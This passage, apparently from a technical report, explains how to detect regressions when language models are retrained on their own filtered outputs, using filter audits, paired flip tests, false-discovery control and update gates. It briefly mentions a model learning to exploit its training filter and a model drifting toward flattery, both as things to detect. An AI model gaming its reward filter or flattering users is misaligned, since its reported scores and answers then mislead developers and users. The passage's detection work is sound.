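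In the three-round run, the vote's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.7% and then to 49.8%, so it can also decline along with the model. It is unclear whether bad votes caused any of these collapses, because Xu and colleagues did not vary the size of the training steps, and overly large steps could also have caused them.

### Whether a better filter would have helped

The AIME results challenge the idea that the filter is the bottleneck. About a fifth of the vote's labels were wrong, but removing those errors made no visible difference. Changing who wrote the solutions, while keeping the answer key, added more than 11 points. A filter can only choose among the solutions it receives, and the model rarely wrote a correct one for the hardest problems.

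Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how wrong votes can do so little harm. All prompts in a batch contribute to one update of the shared parameters, so an error matters only if it pushes in the same direction as many others. They measure this with the part of the vote's update that points away from the answer key's update. Relative to the size of the answer key's update, its size R is given by

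R² = ε · (sₑ² / s_g²) · ( 1 + (εB − 1)·ρₑ ) / ( 1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g )

Here B is the number of prompts in the batch, and ε is the share of them whose majority vote is wrong. The error from one prompt has typical size sₑ, and ρₑ measures how closely the errors from different prompts align. The quantities s_g and ρ_g are the same measures for the updates from correct labels.

Suppose a quarter of the votes are wrong, sₑ and s_g are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R falls from 0.5 for a single prompt to 0.2 for a batch of 256, and approaches zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as aligned as the correct updates, R never falls below 0.25. In five Qwen and Llama models, the errors from voting were close to unrelated. When they instead introduced errors by a shared rule based on answer length, a 20% error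 rate badly misdirected the update, while random errors at the same rate left its direction intact.

This fits the earlier finding that scattered errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to reproduce do lasting damage. But votes are still not equivalent to an answer key over a whole training run. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points after training on votes and 26.2 points after training with the key. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training with the key.

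Xu and colleagues' results on their own borderline problems also give some evidence that a better filter helps. Accuracy rose in all three runs with the answer key, and each gain was larger than the best result with votes. If the filters were equally good, all three answer-key runs would beat all three vote runs by chance only one time in 20. The votes used for these problems were 91 to 95% correct, so a small share of wrong labels may have been enough to make the outcome less reliable. The ratio of lost to gained problems separates the methods less clearly, and Xu and colleagues decline to rank them on three runs each.

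The AIME comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Only one run used the answer key, and the vote-trained runs differed from each other by almost 5 points. Even an effect two or three times the 1.5 points that Zhu and Kang measured with 10% wrong labels would be hard to see here.

Training was also short, with three rounds and about 270 small updates. Under the many-round rule, consistent errors do most of their damage later, after scattered errors have disappeared. All the trained models came from the Qwen family, where even random rewards have sometimes raised mathematics scores.

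The teacher's advantage can't be credited to better selection, because its solutions also contained methods and intermediate steps that the smaller model seldom produced. A cleaner test of the filter would keep the 250 or so problems from each round of vote training and replace only the solutions with wrong labels, using correct solutions from the same model where it had written any. Several runs of each version would show whether those 50 wrong solutions matter.

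## How to detect a regression in one domain

Xu and colleagues' audit covered one subject and took 128 answers to each problem. Few developers could do that for everything their model does. Suppose a developer runs a broader loop that trains one model on mathematics, code, science, medicine, law, factual questions, summaries and verse, with a reward model as the filter. To check whether the model is getting worse in any of the eight domains, the developer can audit the filter before training and compare the old and new models on the same questions after each round.

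### Auditing the filter before training

Before the first round, the current model answers 200 new prompts in each domain. People mark each answer right or wrong without seeing the filter's verdict, and the filter has no access to their marks. The developer computes the filter's true-positive and false-positive rates separately for each domain. The table shows invented results for three of the eight domains, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mathematics and factual questions have the same rates as in the earlier two-domain example.

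| Domain | Wrong answers found | TPR | FPR | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 0.90 (0.81 to 0.95) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.17) | 0.80 (0.69 to 0.86) |
| Factual questions | 60 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.86) | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95) | −0.10 (−0.19 to 0.02) |
| Law | 10 | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.94) | 0.80 (0.49 to 0.94) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.41) |

In law, the model made only ten mistakes in 200 labeled answers, and the filter accepted eight of them. The true FPR could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so this sample is too small to show whether the filter is useful there. Estimating the FPR to within 10 points takes about 100 wrong answers, and a model that is right 95% of the time makes that many in about 2,000 answers. Harder prompts would produce mistakes faster, but the filter might catch those mistakes at a different rate.

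The interval for factual questions also barely includes zero, but an estimate of −0.10 is a good reason to leave that domain out of the training data until more labels are available. The developer should repeat the audit on each new model's answers, because training tends to remove the mistakes that the filter catches and leave the ones it accepts.

### Counting flips in both directions

After each round, the old and new models answer the same held-out questions. Something other than the training filter must score the answers, since the new model may have learned to exploit the filter. A negative flip is a question that the old model answers correctly and the new one answers wrongly, and a positive flip is the reverse.

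The negative flip rate has two definitions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) reports negative flips as a share of all test items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports them as a share of the items the old model got right. If the old model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one misses 65 of those 600, the rate is 6.5% under the first definition and 10.8% under the second.

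A small change in accuracy can hide many changes in individual predictions. When Ricci and colleagues trained an image classifier on additional categories without any special precautions, its error rate on the original categories rose by only 2.85 percentage points. But 9.15% of the images in those categories went from right to wrong, so about 6.3% must have gone from wrong to right.

Negative flips alone don't prove a regression either. On Schröder's fresh exam, accuracy on the programs the original model had answered correctly fell by 37.1 points after the first round. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because accuracy on the programs the original model had missed rose by 3.8 points, and there were about eleven times as many of those. Many of its right answers were probably borderline and correct by chance, and such answers tend to flip after any retraining.

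McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the two kinds of flip. Questions on which the models agree carry no information about which is better, so the test ignores them. If b is the number of negative flips and c the number of positive ones, and the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of at least b negative flips is then

p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed over k from b to b + c

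where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of b + c.

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 60% to 57%, with 65 answers changing from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. A one-sided paired test on these changes gives p = 0.002, which is strong evidence of a loss. A one-sided test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give p = 0.09.

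In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied the paired test to compressed models, but it works equally well for retrained ones. One compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed 8.7% of verdicts without losing accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, which the test detected (p = 0.00002). Rerunning the original model, or serving it with other software or hardware, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of verdicts. The number of changed verdicts is therefore a poor indicator of a regression, and a frozen control shows how many to expect from noise.

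The results also include a loss that pooling would have hidden. A third compressed version scored 0.11 points lower across six benchmarks, and the drop was not significant in the pooled test (p = 0.21). A test based on the benchmark with the largest standardized drop, corrected for picking the worst of six, gave p = 0.014.

The test assumes that the questions are independent, which is doubtful when many come from the same template. Schröder's original exam had 889 programs built from 25 templates. By the ordinary test, the third round improved all four series of models, but only one or two of the improvements remained significant after allowing for the templates. The test also compares only two particular models, so it doesn't show whether the same training would cause the same change again. In one of Schröder's comparisons, retraining on identical data with a different random seed produced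 87 flips one way and 57 the other (p = 0.008).

The scoring program needs a version number too. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) changed how their test software scored a video model without changing the model. A bug fix moved accuracy by 0.2 points but changed the outcome category of 11 of 506 tests. A deliberate change to the scoring changed the category of 214 tests and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, even though correct tests fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because more tests became inconclusive and were excluded from the calculation. After any such change, the developer should rescore the old model with the new software and count unreadable or unfinished answers instead of leaving them out.

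### How many questions each domain needs

Kübler and colleagues give a formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real loss. Solving it for the number of questions gives

N = f·(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here f is the share of questions that change verdict, δ is the loss in accuracy, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the desired power. For a 3-point loss with 10% of questions changing verdict, f is 0.10 and δ is 0.03. With a two-sided 5% level (z₁ = 1.96) and 80% power (z₂ = 0.84), N is about 870 questions. That would produce about 87 flips, typically 57 negative and 30 positive. If the developer tests only for losses, about 690 questions are enough.

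With eight domains, a simple correction divides the 5% significance level by eight. This raises z₁ to 2.73 and N to about 1,420 per domain, or more than 11,000 questions in all. Detecting a 1-point loss would take nine times as many. If 20% of questions changed verdict instead of 10%, N would double.

Many popular benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval has 164 problems, so if 10% of verdicts change, even an uncorrected test would reliably detect only losses of about 7 points or more. "No significant change" on a benchmark this small is weak evidence that the skill is intact, so the developer should also report the interval for the loss.

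Leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip reduces the compute needed for testing. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, and found 5,604 questions, out of 12,032, that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping these questions, nearly half of the exam, kept 86% of the flips for one compressed model and 89% for another. The shortcut is riskier after training, because a model that loses a skill may start failing questions it used to answer correctly every time.

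### Many domains and many rounds

If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, eight tests at the 5% significance level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Over ten rounds, the chance is 98%. Dividing the significance level by eight keeps the chance of a false alarm in each round below 5%, but makes real losses harder to detect.

False-discovery control is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged domains, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05·k/8. It then flags every domain up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit.

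Suppose tests on eight domains give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.015, 0.021, 0.20, 0.34, 0.55 and 0.80. The Bonferroni correction flags only the first, because its limit is 0.00625 for every domain. False-discovery control uses limits that rise with each p-value, starting at 0.00625, 0.0125, 0.01875 and 0.025, so it flags the first four. False-discovery control suits a routine in which each flagged domain just gets a second test on new questions, because a false alarm then does little harm.

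The developer should also compare each new model with the original, because comparisons between consecutive rounds can miss slow losses. If a domain loses 2 points in every round, a test with 1,420 questions at the corrected significance level will miss each loss about 64% of the time. After five rounds, the domain will be down 10 points.

In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) studied this problem in loops that rewrite a model's prompt. A rule that lets each category fall slightly below its previous level does not firmly limit the total loss, because the reference level falls too. They propose comparing each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

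They tested this with Qwen3-4B on six categories of arithmetic and geometry tasks, with 50 proposed edits per run. When the rule used only the average, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the average rose from 39% to 61% while simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 losses were gone by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed them, although users would have had the worse versions in the meantime. With either of the proposed comparisons, no category fell that far in any of 30 runs. The average gain was 6 points smaller with the starting level as the reference, and 10 points smaller with the best level.

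Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With eight domains, 1,420 questions in each, and a 5% chance of error per round, their formula allows each score to be off by up to 4.8 points. A rule with a tolerance of 3 points would then guarantee only that no domain has fallen more than about 12.5 points below its starting score.

### When the test set wears out

A developer who repeatedly chooses models by their scores on the same questions will end up favouring models that happen to do well on those questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring version. With 16 questions for choosing versions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

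The same bias can hide regressions. If the developer rejects each model that shows a loss on the law test and tries again, the model that finally passes may be no better at law than the rejected ones and may have just been lucky on those questions.

One remedy is to keep a separate audit set that the developer never uses to choose models. In Hu and Tang's runs, 64 such questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too large to detect a 3-point loss, so in the eight-domain loop the audit set would need to be about as large as the main test. The developer also has to replace the audit set once its results start to influence decisions.

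A set of test questions can be reused for more rounds if the developer learns only whether each model passed. Hamm and Zhang prove a limit on the error in this case. If the same 1,420 questions per domain are used for ten rounds and at most five models are accepted, each score is off by at most 8.5 points with 95% probability. The limit no longer holds once anyone uses the scores or the failed questions to plan the next round.

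### Gates that limit bad updates

A gate is the test a new version must pass to replace the current one. The simplest kind accepts any version with a higher validation score. Schröder's gate worked this way and accepted all 12 candidates, although the measured gain was not statistically significant for three of them.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, developed a stricter gate called TRUST, which applies false-discovery control to a sequence of updates. It limits what they call the false evolution rate:

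FER = E[ F / max(R, 1) ]

R is the number of updates the gate accepts over the whole run, and F is the number of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε.

For each update, the gate starts with a stake of 1 and in effect bets that the new version is not worse by ε or more. After each validation task, it multiplies the stake by

1 + η·(Y − u)/u, with Y = (1 + D)/2 and u = (1 − ε)/2

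where D is the new version's score on the task minus the old version's, and η is the share of the stake it bets. This leaves out a small correction for reused tasks. If the new version really is worse by ε or more, the stake does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The gate accepts the update if the stake reaches 1/α.

The level α comes from a budget for the whole run. With a budget of 0.30 and 30 rounds, an equal share gives α = 0.01 in the first round, so the stake must reach 100. If the gate accepts that update, α rises to 0.02 in the second round and the stake need only reach 50, because each acceptance allows more errors in total. In the full method, a language model reviews each proposed update and shifts more of the budget to promising ones.

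Gao and colleagues tested the TRUST gate on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models and 30 rounds per run. Of the updates the simple gate accepted, 45.59% brought no improvement or made the agent worse, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The average final gain with TRUST was 24.8 points, only about 1.2 points more than with the simple gate, and the simple gate did better in two of the six settings. Two other gates, which limit the chance of even one bad update, were too strict to be useful. One accepted no updates, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

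The guarantee is loose. With the paper's settings, it ensures only that no more than 30% of accepted updates, on average, will lower the score by 10 points or more. A version that performs exactly like the old one can also pass, since each tie slightly increases the stake. With half the stake at risk on each task, 86 ties in a row would take it past 100. The gate also tests only the average score, so the developer would need a separate check for each domain.

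Hu and Tang found no benefit from stricter gates over whole runs. With 16 questions, a gate calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance, though this difference could be due to chance. Requiring a significant McNemar test lowered scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points on one classification task. The conflict with TRUST probably arises partly because TRUST used 200 validation examples and required only evidence against a large loss, whereas the McNemar gate required a significant improvement on 16 questions.

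The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Hu and Tang changed only prompts or other parts of an agent, not the model's parameters. *BRIDGE* (2026) tested a gate for model updates and found a similar trade-off. In one setting, only 1.1% of the updates the gate accepted were false improvements. Across four settings, the gate kept between 34% and 80% of the useful updates that a naive rule would have accepted.

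### Predicting which answers will flip

If developers could predict negative flips without labels, they could skip much of this testing. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict these flips in six updates between versions of open models, including Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. They tested whether other signals predicted flips better than the new model's confidence in its answer, using AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen flipped item above an unflipped one (0.5 for guessing).

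No signal was best in every domain. Among questions that the old model got right, the new model's confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. For code, likelihood drift was often a better signal. It measures how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answer than the old model assigns to that same answer. On one programming test, likelihood drift reached an AUROC of 0.75 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, compared with 0.67 for confidence. Combining several such comparisons of the old and new models rarely beat the best single one.

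The task is harder in practice because the developer doesn't know which questions the old model got right. Without that information, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In their best example, this prevented 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, but in others it gave no clear benefit, because the old model also got some of those questions wrong. HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, so the programming results are uncertain. These signals may help a developer choose which answers to label first, but they can't replace the labels.

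### Testing behaviour that benchmarks leave out

A model can keep its benchmark score and still become less reliable on slightly different inputs. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that changes inputs in ways that should have a predictable effect on the answer. For example, adding spaces or a typing error should leave the answer the same. The tool counts how often each version of the model behaves as expected, using only inputs that both versions classify correctly in their original form.

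In 81 comparisons across four successive versions of small text classifiers, a testing tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one update, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 46% to 73%, but the share of answers that stayed the same when spaces were added to the text fell from 69% to 45%, measured on 7,513 examples. The tool flags changes beyond a fixed threshold, so a developer working with small samples should add a significance test.

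A program can similarly check whether the lines of a language model's poem rhyme, whether its summary stays within the requested length, or whether its answer to a multiple-choice question changes when the options are reordered. These checks need no answer key. A rhyme check could have caught Llama 2-Chat's decline in rhyming before anyone read the poems.

### Finding domains that nobody listed

All of these tests can detect a regression only in a domain that someone thought to test. Hamm and Zhang point out that their guarantees don't cover any behaviour that the categories leave out.

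A developer can find missing domains by grouping real prompts by similarity. The developer converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, uses a clustering program to form perhaps 50 groups, and samples the same number of prompts from each. Without equal sampling, rare skills would hardly appear. If one prompt in a thousand asks for verse, a random sample of 2,000 contains about two. People or an independent judge then compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which model wrote which answer.

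The group with the worst result may be worst only by chance. With 50 groups of 40 comparisons each and two equally good models, the new model would win only about 32% of comparisons in its worst group. The developer needs to repeat the comparison with new prompts from that group before concluding that anything has changed.

Clustering by topic can miss changes that cut across topics, such as flattery. To find them, people can read pairs of answers from the new model and several earlier versions and describe any differences they notice, without a checklist. A language model can also suggest differences from a large number of pairs. Evaluators then test each suggestion on new prompts, for example by measuring how often each version agrees with a user's false statement. At both Meta and OpenAI, people noticed that something was off while the overall scores looked good, and open-ended comparisons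 make such impressions a regular part of the process.

### Locating the cause

Suppose the paired test finds a 3-point loss on factual questions and a second set of questions confirms it. The developer should first read the negative flips, the questions marked right for the old model and wrong for the new one. If the new answers are correct but in an unexpected format, or are cut off at the length limit, the problem may lie in the scoring or the style of the answers, and retraining with a different filter would be premature.

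If the loss is real, the developer can go back to the model from before the round and repeat the round with one change at a time:

- Better filter: people or an answer key replace the reward model for factual questions, with the same prompts and the same number of training examples.
- Earlier data: part of the training set consists of examples from earlier rounds, as in the repair of Llama 2-Chat.
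- More prompts: the training set includes more factual questions, with the original filter.

The next table shows the changes in factual accuracy, in percentage points, that one might see under two different causes. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the round | If the filter rewards errors | If the model is forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with new random seeds | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Better filter | −0.3 | −2.6 |
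| Earlier data | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| More prompts | −5.0 | −1.2 |

Adding prompts from the affected domain separates the two causes most clearly, because it should worsen the regression if the filter tends to select wrong answers and reduce it if the model only lacks practice. The effect of mixing in earlier data is harder to interpret, because it can help a little in either case. It helps maintain old skills, but it also reduces the share of training data made up of new examples that the filter wrongly accepted. If the better filter and the earlier data each reduce the regression, both causes may contribute, and a run that combines the two changes would show whether their effects add up.

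The versions should also have the same number of training steps. Schröder compared three rounds of training with a single round on the same amount of data, but the three rounds used 57% more steps. The extra training could have caused even a clear difference.

Each version needs several runs with different seeds. Xu and colleagues' three vote-trained models differed by almost 5 points on competition problems, so a 3-point difference between two single runs would be weak evidence. If repeated runs typically vary by 1 point, averages of three runs have to differ by at least 1.6 points before the developer can reasonably attribute the difference to the change in the recipe. Running each of the four versions in the table three times takes 12 runs. Small models or shortened rounds can reduce the compute needed, provided that the original recipe still causes the regression in them.
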